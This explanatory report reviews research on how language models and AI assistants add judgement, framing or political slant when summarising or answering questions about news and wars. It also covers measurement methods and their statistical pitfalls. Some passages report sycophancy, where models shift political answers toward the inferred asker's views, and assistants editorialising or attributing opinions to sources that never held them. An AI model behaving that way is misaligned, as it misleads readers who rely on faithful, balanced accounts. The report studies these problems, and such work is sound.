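A jury of GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled each summary "framed" or "not framed" by majority vote. "Framed" covered selective emphasis and omission as well as evaluative wording and blame, so the label is much broader than stance leakage. For one article, the human summary said that, according to a study, shops in South Africa had sold donkey, water buffalo and goat meat as burgers and sausages. A system's summary described a "growing scandal".

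An expert in framing analysis then labelled 320 randomly chosen machine summaries and settled uncertain cases with a second expert. Kappa between the expert labels and the jury's was 0.616. The experts found framing in 77.8% of the summaries the jury had flagged and in 16.3% of the others. Pastorino and Moosavi therefore gave every flagged summary a weight of 0.778 and every other summary 0.163, and averaged the weights of each system's summaries to get its framing rate.

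On this measure, large models such as GPT-4, Claude and LLaMA often framed more than the human writers. Smaller ones such as BART and FLAN-T5 often framed less, possibly because their summaries were too poor to express a frame clearly. Within a model family, however, larger versions tended to frame slightly less (a correlation of −0.44), so size alone doesn't explain the results.

Systems with extra training on XSum had rates about 8 to 19 percentage points lower than the same systems without it, perhaps because that training taught them to imitate the BBC's one-sentence summaries.

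The researchers also sorted the summaries into six topics, including conflicts and crime. The human rate was highest for political news, at about 53%, and lowest for health and science, at 31%. Nearly all the large models exceeded the human rate for politics, and many did for health and science.

Framed texts were also longer, averaging 147 words against 83. If those averages are right, some systems wrote far more than one sentence and so had more room for framing than the human writers did. All 27 systems date from before 2025, so the rates are a poor guide to current assistants.

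A more basic problem with the calibration is that no system can have a framing rate below 16.3% or above 77.8%, however it writes. The rate is 16.3% if the jury flags none of a system's summaries and 77.8% if it flags all of them. If it flags 300 of 1,000, the rate is 0.3 × 0.778 + 0.7 × 0.163, or 34.8%.

This is because the weights depend on how common added judgement was in the expert sample. In the 1,000-summary example, where the true rate is 4%, 40% of the flagged summaries and 0.9% of the others contain added judgement. If the true rate were 50%, those shares would be 94% and 17% for the same detector. A tester who applied the weights from the 50% set to the 4% set would get a rate of about 24% instead of 4%.

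Lee and colleagues show that this type of correction is biased whenever the true rate differs between the calibration set and the set being measured. The Rogan–Gladen formula avoids that bias if sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

The 320 expert labels average only about 12 per system, so Pastorino and Moosavi had to pool them across systems. Pooled weights tend to overstate the rate of a system that seldom frames and understate the rate of one that frames often, so the true differences between systems may be larger than the published ones. The comparison with people is also less reliable, because the expert sample contained no human-written summaries and the jury may make different errors on them.

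The published weights and kappa imply that the jury's sensitivity and specificity were both about 0.8 on the expert sample. With those values, the Rogan–Gladen formula turns 300 flags in 1,000 summaries into a rate of about 17%, about half the 34.8% that the published method gives. The 17% figure isn't reliable for any one system either, because the jury's errors may vary between systems. If the jury flagged none of a system's summaries, that would be evidence of such variation, since a jury with a specificity of 0.8 wrongly flags about a fifth of unframed summaries.

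Even perfect calibration would not turn these results into rates of stance leakage, because Pastorino and Moosavi compared the machine summaries with human summaries, not with the articles. A system may have repeated a frame from the article that the human writer left out. The study is evidence that large models framed news more often than the BBC's summary writers, but it doesn't show that the frames were missing from the articles.

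### Reporting direction

A tester should publish separate counts of the additions for and against each party. Suppose a model adds blame against Arvia to 10 summaries and against Belmora to 10, but adds praise for Belmora to 12 and for Arvia to only 2. Counting only the blame would make the model look even-handed. With the praise included, 22 additions favour Belmora and 12 favour Arvia.

The report should also give the number of cases that favour neither side. In Abboud and colleagues' study of legal analyses, 171 pairs about Iran and Israel treated Israel more favourably, 22 treated Iran more favourably, and 66 favoured neither. When the researchers hid the countries' names from the judge in a small subset, Iran's share of the one-sided pairs rose from 13% to 36%. Part of the lean towards Israel may therefore have come from the judge, although hiding the names also removed information it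 could legitimately have used.

Swapped-actor pairs allow a formal test of direction. In the earlier India–Pakistan example, 12 summaries in 100 contained added blame when India attacked, and four in 100 did when Pakistan attacked. Suppose instead that these figures came from 100 different reports, with one summary of each version.

| | Pakistan attacks: blame added | Pakistan attacks: no blame added | Total |
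|---|---|---|---|
| India attacks: blame added | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| India attacks: no blame added | 1 | 87 | 88 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

McNemar's test uses only the ten pairs in which the two summaries differ. If the names made no difference, each of these pairs would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. With b and c as the two counts, the test statistic is:

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c) = (9 − 1)² ÷ 10 = 6.4

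The p-value is about 0.011, so a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time by chance. This calculation is approximate with so few pairs, and the exact coin-toss probability is 0.021. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found the exact version too cautious and recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which gives 0.012 here. Its false-positive rate stayed below 5% in all 9,595 scenarios they examined. The tester should also publish the size of the difference, eight percentage points, with an interval from about two to 14.

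A tester who compares many models needs a stricter significance threshold. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used McNemar's test to compare 17 models' answers about Taiwan's sovereignty in Chinese and English. In 17 tests at the 5% level, about one would look significant by chance even if no model were biased.

McNemar's test doesn't correct for a detector's errors. If the detector raises more false alarms about one country than about the other, then with enough pairs the test will show a slant even if the language model has none.

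People should therefore code both summaries in every pair where the detector flags at least one, and the tester should run McNemar's test on their labels. People should also code a random sample of the remaining pairs, in case the detector misses more blame against one country than against the other.

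## How often summaries and AI assistants add judgement

In one large study, journalists found significant editorialisation in 6% of AI assistants' answers about the news. In another, about 5% of web browsers' summaries of politically neutral articles leaned left or right. The figures are similar mostly by coincidence, because the studies measured different things. Neither study counted judgements on the sides in a war.

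### Answers from AI assistants

For the EBU study, 22 broadcasters working in 14 languages put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in late May and early June 2025. The questions came from audiences. Each began with an instruction to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, and its journalists assessed the answers.

The journalists assessed 2,709 answers, but the 6% for editorialisation covers only the 2,221 that drew on the broadcaster's content or claimed to.

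Three of the published examples of editorialisation are answers to the question "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Perplexity told the German broadcaster ZDF that Trump had used "his own, politically motivated formula", although neither of the ZDF reports it cited described the formula that way. ChatGPT's "simplistic, even flawed" and its closing verdict about "exaggerated figures" also came from answers to this question. The other examples are about climate change.

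Gemini had the highest rate, at 11%, compared with about 5% for the other three assistants combined. This may partly reflect how Gemini credits its sources, because the EBU counted only opinions that readers might attribute to the broadcaster. An assistant that often writes "according to ARD" will therefore have more of its opinions counted. In 54% of its answers, Gemini made a claim about its sources that was wrong or impossible to check, such as crediting a broadcaster without linking to any of its reports. No other assistant did this in more than 4% of answers.

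The rate also varied between broadcasters, from 2% to 15%. Each broadcaster contributed only about 100 answers to this count. If the true rate were 6% everywhere, chance would probably spread the results from about 2% to 11% or 12%. Chance could therefore explain the lowest rate, but probably not the highest. The assistants may have performed worse in the language of the broadcaster with the highest rate, or its journalists may have been stricter. The EBU tried to make all the journalists apply the scale consistently, but acknowledges that some differences probably remained.

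The 6% leaves out lost attributions, which the EBU counted separately as failures to distinguish opinion from fact. It found significant problems of that kind in 6% of answers too. The combined rate is between about 6% and 12%, depending on how many answers had both faults. Some of these opinions concern policies rather than parties or events, so the rate of stance leakage could be below 6%.

The BBC's own results suggest that the assistants improved between December 2024 and mid-2025. The share of answers with significant problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% of 362 answers to 3% of 237, a drop too large to be chance. Editorialisation fell too, and the evaluators had the impression that fewer answers ended with an opinionated conclusion. But the BBC used paid versions of some assistants in the first round and free versions in the second, and it changed some of its methods between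 rounds.

One of the 30 questions was "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", and 46% of the answers to it had a significant problem other than sourcing. That figure combines wrong facts, missing context and added opinion, so it doesn't measure how often the answers added judgement.

### Summaries in web browsers

In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) tested a simpler task, summarising the page that a user has open. In February and March 2026, they used this feature in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's browser, Comet, on 13,777 political articles from 15 American news outlets, five each from the left, centre and right. This produced 41,331 summaries.

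The language model GPT-5.2 scored every article and summary separately on a five-point scale from far left to far right. It also scored their attitudes to the two main American parties and their levels of anger and fear. A smaller program, trained on news posts, labelled each text as negative or not.

| Measure | Articles without it whose summaries gained it | Articles with it whose summaries had less of it |
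|---|---|---|
| Left or right lean | 2.6% | 30.8% |
| Stance on a party | 1.6% | 33.0% |
| Negativity | 8.8% | 34.8% |
| Anger | 2.3% | 56.1% |
| Fear | 11.7% | 21.2% |

Xia and colleagues report that 94.7% of the neutral articles received neutral summaries, so 5.3% did not. This is consistent with the 2.6% if that figure is the average of two rates, one for neutral articles that gained a left-wing lean and one for those that gained a right-wing lean. The 30.8% is an average of this kind, since summaries reduced the lean of 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones. The 33.0% for party stance is the average of four rates, for and against each party. By the same reasoning, about 3% of summaries gained a stance on a given party, rather than 1.6%.

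The 5.3% is therefore the right figure for how often a neutral article gained a political lean. It amounts to roughly 1,300 summaries.

Some of those summaries may not have added any political lean. In a check on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, GPT-5.2's score for political lean matched a human annotator's 80% of the time. If GPT-5.2 wrongly scores a slightly left-leaning article as neutral but scores its summary correctly, the summary will appear to have added a lean that was already in the article.

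The results by outlet fit this explanation. About 6% of neutral articles from left-leaning outlets received left-leaning summaries, and almost none received right-leaning ones. Of the neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% received right-leaning summaries and 1% received left-leaning ones. Xia and colleagues suggest that the outlet's politics may have influenced the browsers, or that the articles themselves differed. Scoring errors can also hide a lean that a browser added, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 5.3%.

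### Summaries that remove judgement

All three browsers reduced political lean far more often than they introduced it. Scoring errors also inflate this result, because a neutral article that GPT-5.2 wrongly scores as left-wing will seem to lose its lean if the summary is scored correctly. Comparing the overall share of neutral texts is safer, since random errors of equal size in both directions would leave it unchanged. GPT-5.2 scored 61% of the articles as neutral, compared with 63% of Comet's summaries, 68% of Chrome's and 75% of Edge's. By this measure, Comet hardly changed the balance, while Edge clearly made the news more neutral. Part of the change may occur because summaries are shorter and give the scorer less evidence of a lean.

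This is better evidence of neutralisation than the test by Kennedy and colleagues, because here the same model scored both the article and the summary. Xia and colleagues think the effect could be good for readers, who see less partisan and less angry news, but point out that it also hides some of what the journalist meant to convey. In a test of faithfulness, neutralisation counts as an error.

Edge's summaries were more neutral than the original for 53% of right-leaning articles, compared with 34% of left-leaning ones. Edge usually introduced its summaries as "clear" and "concise", but it sometimes called them "neutral" instead. It did this in 6.6% of its summaries of pro-Republican articles and 1.9% of its summaries of pro-Democratic ones.

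### Where the added negativity came from

To find out why some summaries were more negative or fearful than their articles, Xia and colleagues read 159 articles without negativity for which all three browsers had produced a negative summary. They also read 70 articles without fear for which all three summaries expressed fear.

If each browser had independently added negativity to 8.8% of the articles that had none, all three would have done so for only about five articles, so the overlap was not random. Either something in the articles led every browser to write a more negative summary, or the scoring program missed negativity that was already there.

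The most common cause was compression. A 20-paragraph MSNBC article on whether Americans would receive "DOGE dividend checks", payments from government savings, gave detailed calculations and quoted both sides. The summaries opened with the blunt conclusion that the payments would almost certainly not happen. Other summaries dropped hedges or mitigating details. An article in The Hill described a contested Democratic primary at length, and its summaries used words such as "flashpoint" and "tension". In one case, only the order changed. The article reported that a fire was under control before explaining how it had started, while the summaries began with the outbreak.

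Under the coding rule, most of these changes count as framing rather than added judgement. "Flashpoint", for example, is a new and dramatic word, but it doesn't blame either candidate. The 8.8% and 11.7% are therefore poor estimates of stance leakage, though the changes might give a reader a gloomier view of the events.

In a separate check, the researchers compared 880 sentences from 90 summaries with the articles and found changes closer to added judgement. In 37 sentences, or about 4%, the summary overstated or overinterpreted what the article implied. One summary said that officials seemed to have chosen library books for removal by keywords about gender and diversity "rather than academic merit". The article had only implied that contrast, so the summary made the criticism more explicit.

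Another 51 sentences, or about 6%, contained attribution errors, often because the summary merged statements by different people. One summary attributed details of planned immigration raids to both rights advocates and local officials, when they had come from a single advocate. When the statement is an accusation, this kind of error makes one person's view look like a consensus.

Completely invented claims were much rarer, appearing in nine sentences. According to one, Trump had declined to name a start date or the target cities for immigration raids because of security concerns, but the article gave no reason. A reader could take the invented reason as a justification, so it is an added motive as well as a factual error.

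Most of the 880 sentences don't praise or blame anyone, and the researchers checked facts rather than judgements, so these percentages are not rates of stance leakage either. But the summaries averaged almost ten sentences each, so an error that occurs in 4% of sentences could affect a much larger share of summaries.

### Articles about wars in the browser study

About 13% of the articles covered the Middle East (1,234) or Russia and Ukraine (557). Xia and colleagues found that news about these conflicts was among the most likely to become more politically neutral when summarised. For the Middle East, the summaries reduced the lean of 45% of left-leaning articles and 33% of right-leaning ones. Negative articles about either conflict were also more likely to receive neutral summaries than negative articles on miscellaneous topics such as housing, sport and air travel.

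The exception was fear, which the browsers added when summarizing 20% of the Middle East articles that expressed none, compared with 11.7% across all topics. They reduced fear in only 18% of the Middle East articles that expressed it. The difference between 20% and 18% is not statistically significant, and the 20% may come from a small number of articles, since war reports without any fear are presumably uncommon. The result is still a reason to check war summaries for lost hedges and alarming first sentences.

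None of these scores shows whether a summary took a side in the war. The instructions to GPT-5.2 explained "left" and "right" through American issues such as welfare spending, taxes, immigration and abortion. Perplexity's answer about a "restrained" Iran and an "aggressive" Israel could easily have scored as politically neutral on that scale, and so could an answer with the two adjectives reversed. A summary can also report fear without judging either party, as in "Residents fear further strikes".

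### Earlier models and rewritten essays

*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries changed the tone of 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Four older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, wrote the summaries. GPT-4o mini then labelled each interview and summary as positive, neutral or negative. Depending on which model wrote them, between 22% and 26% of the summaries had a different label from the interview.

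Of all the summaries, 7.3% to 8.6% were negative summaries of neutral interviews. The share of neutral interviews that turned negative must be higher, because the total also includes summaries of positive and negative interviews. If half the interviews were neutral, for example, about 15% to 17% of them would have turned negative. Another 8.9% to 13.1% of all summaries were neutral summaries of negative interviews, so these older models made the opposite change more often.

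A summary can be labelled differently from its source without adding a judgement. Alessa and colleagues, who also tested product reviews, give the example of a review of a tablet. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative. Every complaint in the summary is also in the review, which explains that the customer is returning the tablet. The summary only left out some of the praise.

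The researchers had tested GPT-4o mini on 500 Amazon reviews, where its labels matched the star ratings 92% of the time. It may do worse on interviews, in which several people express different views. If a guest condemns a government and the presenter doesn't, the right label for the whole interview isn't obvious.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, studied revision instead of summarising. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students wrote in 2021, along with an expert's feedback on each, and had GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku revise the essays. The revisions contained 37–54% more words that a standard list classes as positive and 24–38% more that it classes as negative. When the students revised their own essays, their use of each kind of emotional word typically changed by less than 5%. In their introduction, the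 researchers describe the models' effect as roughly a doubling, which is well above the increases they measured.

Even when asked for minimal edits, the models produced versions with 40–87% more adjectives than the students' drafts. Many adjectives are harmless, but some, such as "aggressive" and "disproportionate", can add judgement. When asked to correct only the grammar of one essay, Claude Haiku removed "perhaps" from the student's statement that "perhaps America is not ready" for self-driving cars. Some of the browser summaries also became more alarming because they left out similar qualifiers.

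More emotional words don't always mean a stronger stance. In a separate experiment, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness and let some of them use a language model. The share of essays that took neither side was 69% higher among people who relied heavily on the model than among people who had no access to one. A model can make a text more emotional in one task and less opinionated in another, and counting emotional words would not detect the second effect.

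Even the direction of the change in tone is uncertain. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had older open models improve arguments in several text collections, including the same set of student essays. The models made the English texts more negative and a set of very short German texts more positive. In the study by Abdulhai and colleagues, positive words increased more than negative ones. The studies used different models and instructions, and Huber and Niklaus scored overall tone instead of counting positive and negative words separately.

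### Why the figures differ

| Study | What the model did | What counted | Result | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBU | Answered a question using its own choice of sources | A significant opinion that readers might attribute to the broadcaster | 6% of answers using its content | News, including a few questions about conflicts |
| Xia and colleagues | Summarised an open web page | A change from neutral to left or right | 5.3% of summaries of neutral articles | US political news, 13% of it about the Middle East or Russia and Ukraine |
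| Alessa and colleagues | Summarised a supplied interview | A change from neutral to negative | 7–9% of all summaries | Mixed news |
| Abdulhai and colleagues | Revised an essay | Negative words on a list | 24–38% more of them | Self-driving cars |

Methods of measuring added judgement differ most in whether they check individual words or score the whole text. Suppose a 200-word summary of a neutral report is faithful except that it calls one air strike "disproportionate". A journalist comparing the summary with the report would record an added judgement. A model asked to rate the summary on a scale from far left to far right would probably still rate it neutral. A negativity score might not change either, because the report already described deaths and destruction. Conversely, a summary that leaves out every mitigating detail may score as negative when the report scored as neutral, even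 if it adds no judgement.

How much judgement an assistant adds also depends on the task. Some questions in the EBU study, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", called for a verdict. The assistants also searched for their own sources, and a word taken from one page counts as an addition if the answer cites another. The browsers only had to summarise one article, so they should have added fewer judgements, other things being equal. But 19 of the 144 sentences that the researchers couldn't verify against the article came from other material on the page, such as the title of a video.

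The choice of labeller can change the measured rate by more than the gap between 5% and 6%. The EBU's journalists knew their own organisation's reporting well but had a stake in how it was represented. Automatic labels avoid that conflict of interest but have their own errors, and the three models that Chandra and colleagues tested disagreed widely about the same BBC war coverage.

Human coders also disagree about loaded words. In *Framing by Wording, Framing by Selection* (2026), an analysis of French news headlines, coders agreed least on loaded vocabulary, with a kappa of 0.54. The researchers attributed this to real ambiguity in the task. Two careful teams could therefore report different rates for the same summaries.

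Reported rates also depend on what each study counts as a case. The EBU's 6% covers only significant editorialisation, while the much higher framing rates in *Frame In, Frame Out* also include selective emphasis and omission.

The age of the models explains some of the differences, but we can't tell how much. Alessa and colleagues tested models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, the EBU tested the assistants available in mid-2025, and the browser summaries date from early 2026. The tasks and measures also changed, so we can't infer a trend from these figures. The BBC's two rounds are the closest to a repeated measurement, but they covered only six months.

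The EBU's 6% is the most useful starting point for planning a test on war reports, because journalists looked for opinions in the answers that the cited source did not contain. The rate could be lower when a model has one neutral report to summarise and no leading question to answer, or higher because many ordinary words for acts of war imply blame. A pilot of 200 summaries, each of a different report, would give a rough estimate. If 12 of them contained a significant added judgement, the 95% interval would run from about 3% to 10%.

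## Whether the added judgement favours one side

How often a model adds judgement doesn't show whether the additions favour one side. Most research on slant doesn't show this either, because researchers usually ask a model for its opinions or have it write essays, mostly about domestic politics, rather than have it restate a report. They then see whose views the answers resemble. Studies from 2026 also found that the same model can lean left in one test and not in another, which makes such results harder to interpret.

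### Political slant in the latest tests

*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 150,000 Swedish texts from six models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, in the weeks before Sweden's September 2026 election. The models were asked for speeches, letters, opinion pieces and similar texts on 107 policy proposals. An LLM judge scored each text from +2 (only arguments in favour) to −2 (only arguments against).

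The researchers then compared the models' average scores with the positions of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but the gaps were small. After a correction for the number of comparisons, no model was significantly closer to one party than to another.

The models' average distances from the parties all fell between 1.45 and 1.92, which is weaker evidence of even-handedness than it sounds. Every party's position had a value of −2, −1, +1 or +2, so a model that wrote balanced texts on every proposal would be one to two points away from every party. The averages are also too similar to distinguish the parties clearly, and they hide disagreements between models on single issues. On whether health and education staff should have to report undocumented migrants, Grok scored +1.2, while the other five models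 averaged almost exactly zero.

The requests that the researchers call neutral may not have been neutral. In their example, the neutral version asks for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is one side of the argument. That wording may help explain why no model wrote mostly against any of the 107 proposals.

A model's answers also depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) put questions from American opinion surveys to six models. The models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' on 70–77% of the 500 questions that most divide the two parties' supporters. That share fell to 14–43% when the prompt began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", and rose to 85–93% when the asker identified as a progressive Democrat.

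Törnberg and Schimmel think that a bare survey question already suggests that a left-leaning academic is asking, and that the models adapt to that person. In a follow-up, even when the prompt said nothing about the asker, the models predicted 75% of the time that the asker wanted the Democratic answer. But the shift to the right is much larger partly because a share that starts above 70% can't rise very far. The models that leaned furthest left also moved furthest right, but they had further to move, and there were only six models.

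In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) compared language models' answers to general political questions with their votes on concrete decisions. On a Swiss election questionnaire, 66 models mostly agreed more with left-wing politicians than with right-wing ones. Barmettler then had nine leading models vote on 48 real Swiss referendums, after giving them a summary from the official voters' booklet. One model refused almost every time. Most of the other eight agreed most with a centrist party. Their agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower than on the questionnaire, while their agreement with the centre-right FDP was only six points lower. Some of the drop comes from replacing a four-point answer scale with yes or no, but that doesn't explain why agreement with the Social Democrats fell so much more.

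Two models rejected most of the proposals (94% for Grok and 83% for Mistral), with no significant difference between progressive and conservative ones. A test using only progressive proposals would have made both models look right-wing.

Barmettler also reports that a model's position on the questionnaire did not predict its votes. The correlation was −0.25, but with eight models, the true relationship could be anything from strongly negative to fairly strongly positive. The referendums had already taken place, so the votes may partly reflect results the models learned in training. GPT-5.4, for example, sided with the Swiss majority 98% of the time.

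### Questionnaires, writing tasks and users' impressions

The best-known questionnaire is the Political Compass, which places people on left–right and libertarian–authoritarian scales based on whether they agree with 62 statements. It takes little effort to run and makes models easy to compare. But researchers usually force the model to choose one of the listed answers, which few ordinary users do. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues showed that models often took different positions when they could answer in their own words.

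Their objection led to *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025), which combined 3,916 writing requests from real chatbot conversations, such as "write a blog about", with 212 political issues. It tested eight models from late 2024 on a sample of the requests. Each model took the same position in at least half of its texts on more than 70% of the issues, although that position was often neutral.

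For 20 of the issues, the researchers also had the views of American voters. On a scale from −1 to +1, the models were on average about 0.3 from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. All the models strongly supported same-sex marriage, for example. These were the issues for which the researchers could find voter data, so the result may not hold for American politics in general, and it is very little evidence about wars.

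A writing test shows what text users would get, but an LLM usually judges which way the text leans. In 2025, Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked about 10,000 Americans to judge models' answers to 30 political questions. According to a summary by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, users overwhelmingly thought popular models leaned left. Even Democrats tended to think so, which makes it harder to attribute the result to Republican suspicion.

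Readers' impressions of bias are of limited use for detecting stance leakage, because a reader who sees only a summary can't know whether a word like "disproportionate" came from the source or from the model. These impressions do matter commercially, since people may stop using an assistant they think is biased.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test the company ran on its own models. According to Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests*, it used roughly 500 prompts covering about 100 topics, each worded from five political perspectives. An LLM judge checked for five faults, including personal political opinions, one-sided coverage and language that escalates the user's own. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its models were close to objective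 on neutral or mildly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. In the test, GPT-5 showed about 30% less bias than earlier models.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers showed signs of political bias. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so this figure doesn't show how often its political answers are biased. The result for charged prompts is more relevant here, because people often ask about wars in one side's vocabulary.

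Anthropic's test gives a model pairs of opposing requests. eWeek's *Anthropic* describes one pair, which asks for an argument that the Affordable Care Act, a US health-insurance law, strengthens healthcare and an argument that it weakens healthcare. A model scores well if it helps equally with both. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* reported in November 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Claude models 95%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%.

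Claude graded the answers in Anthropic's test, including its own, so Anthropic had GPT-5 grade 250 of the prompts as well. The two graders disagreed most about Llama 4, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair as even-handed when one of the answers sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both companies' tests. A model could score 100% on Anthropic's test and still call one army "aggressive" in a summary, because the test measures how willingly the model argues for each side when told to.

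### Favouritism between countries

A left–right score doesn't show which side a model would favour in most wars, so tests that compare countries are more relevant. The most detailed is Abboud and colleagues' study of legal analyses in which the countries were swapped. The largest difference between countries in conflict or tension and the control countries was in framing, meaning how loaded the language was.

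The table shows which country came off better in each pair of answers, with all seven models combined. The last two columns give the first country's share of the pairs that favoured one side. They cover only a subset of the answers, which the judge scored once with the countries' names visible and once with them hidden.

| Countries | First favoured | Second favoured | Neither | First country's share, names visible | First country's share, names hidden |
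|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia–Ukraine | 28 | 176 | 48 | 18% | 28% |
| North Korea–South Korea | 23 | 192 | 50 | 16% | 35% |
| China–United States | 48 | 154 | 64 | 21% | 46% |
| Serbia–Kosovo | 54 | 120 | 99 | 27% | 30% |
| India–Pakistan | 124 | 49 | 85 | 61% | 67% |
| Israel–Palestine | 102 | 75 | 82 | 69% | 36% |

The lean towards Ukraine is among the clearest, and most of it remained when the judge couldn't see the names. The lean towards the United States over China almost disappeared when the names were hidden, so much of it may have come from the judge. For Israel and Palestine, hiding the names reversed the direction, and a second way of asking the judge about direction also gave the opposite answer. Abboud and colleagues don't treat that result as robust. Each percentage in the last two columns comes from 27 to 38 pairs, so small changes mean little.

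The United States and Canada, which are not in conflict, are a useful comparison. The models favoured the United States in 42 pairs and Canada in 16, so the United States had 72% of the one-sided pairs. India's share against Pakistan in the full set was also 72%, so a lean of that size need not have anything to do with a war. Ukraine's share against Russia was higher, at 86%.

There is some evidence that models favour the country where their developer is based. In the IssueBench study, Alibaba's Qwen model usually wrote positively about China's political system, whereas the American models were more negative. But *Do language models favor their home countries?* (2025), which tested how four models rate world leaders, found that China's DeepSeek favoured China and also rated some Western leaders highly. In the legal analyses, two newer Qwen models were especially uneven when China was involved,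 though this may be partly because they tended to dispute the facts of only one version.

### Answers that change with the language of the question

A model can also favour different sides in different languages. In *How user language affects conflict fatality estimates in ChatGPT*, Steinert and Kazenwadel (2025) asked GPT-3.5 how many people had died in each of 50 Israeli airstrikes on Palestinian targets and 50 Turkish airstrikes on Kurdish ones. One question was about deaths "in the Israeli airstrike on August 21, 2014 in the Nuseirat refugee camp". They asked each question 50 times in the attacker's language and 50 times in the language of the people attacked.

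GPT-3.5's estimates of deaths were 34% lower in Hebrew than in Arabic, and 33% lower in Turkish than in Kurdish. The model was also much more likely to deny that a strike had happened, or to describe a different event, when the question was in the attacker's language. Some Turkish answers described 13 Turks whom Kurdish militants had killed in a cave, instead of the people killed in the Turkish airstrike. If evasive answers count as zero deaths, the average gap is more than 50%.

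When the researchers asked what had happened in the Israeli strikes, the Arabic answers mentioned killed children six times as often as the Hebrew ones. The Hebrew answers used the word "terrorist" more than six times as often as the Arabic ones.

The Arabic answers gave higher death tolls than Arabic news reports of the same strikes, and those reports matched an independent conflict database. The difference between the languages therefore doesn't show that the Arabic answers were accurate and the Hebrew ones minimised the deaths. Steinert and Kazenwadel think GPT-3.5 confused the strikes with deadlier, better-known ones. A small check with GPT-4 showed the same pattern between languages, but both models are now old.

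The effect on restatements could be much smaller. A model summarising a report of nine deaths can copy the number in any language. The choice between "fighter" and "terrorist" is a more plausible problem, especially in translation, where the model has to choose a new word.

Territorial disputes raise the same issue. In 2024, Bryan Li, Samar Haider and Chris Callison-Burch published multiple-choice questions in 49 languages about 251 disputed territories, such as the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. Each question appears in the languages of the countries that claim the territory. They found many cases in which a model assigned a territory to a different country when the language changed. The models had to choose from a fixed set of answers, so the objection to political questionnaires also applies to this test.

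Language doesn't always have this effect. In *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?*, Weeber, Ceron and Padó (2025) compared models' opinions on European policy questions in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian. After they excluded models whose answers changed too much with the wording, the remaining six showed very few significant differences between languages. When they trained two models towards left- or right-wing views using only English texts, the models' opinions moved by almost the same amount in all five languages.

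The results probably differ in part because German and Spanish speakers aren't on opposite sides of a war, so texts in the two languages don't contain opposing accounts of one. The effect of language also depends on the model. In the Swiss referendum study, GPT-5.4 voted the same way in all four national languages 98% of the time, but Mistral's model did so only 50% of the time. A tester who works only in English could therefore miss a slant that Arabic or Hebrew speakers would encounter, and should test in both sides' languages if bilingual coders are available.

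The user's nationality seems to matter less than the language. When Abboud and colleagues introduced the user as a law student from one of the two countries, many of the answers changed, but almost as often against the student's country as in its favour. Only one of the seven models shifted significantly towards the user's side. By contrast, Törnberg and Schimmel found a large effect from party labels, perhaps because an opinion survey leaves more room to please the user than a legal analysis does.

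### Model forecasts about Russia and Ukraine

The studies of countries use imaginary or old events. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, instead had models predict events in a current war. The 111 questions, all about Ukraine, came from Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. Sixty-five were about territory, typically whether one side would control a given city by a given date. Four models made about 93,000 predictions, some without any news and some with English-language news.

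The researchers also analysed the wording of 444 of the models' written explanations, all produced with English news available. A program that searched for verbs close to each country's name found 2.3 to 3.7 times as many offensive verbs, such as "capture" and "assault", near Russia as near Ukraine, depending on the model. "Advance into" appeared near Russia 77 times and never near Ukraine. Phrases like "despite Ukrainian resistance, Russia continues to advance" occurred 30 times, while the reverse, in which Ukraine holds out despite Russian pressure, occurred 6 times.

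Much of this reflects the war. Russia invaded Ukraine, and in 2025 it was the side trying to take most of the cities in question, so a faithful summary would use "advance" and "capture" more often for Russia. Choi and colleagues reject equal treatment of countries that behave differently, and by that standard, using offensive verbs equally often for both sides would be biased.

Part of the difference also comes from how the verbs were counted. The explanations mentioned Russia about 1.6 to 1.8 times as often as Ukraine, which gave more chances to count a verb near Russia's name. If the published ratios compare total counts, as they appear to, the verbs appeared only about 1.5 to 2.1 times as often per mention of Russia as per mention of Ukraine. A verb near one side's name may also describe what the other side did, as in "Ukraine stopped Russia's attempt to capture the town".

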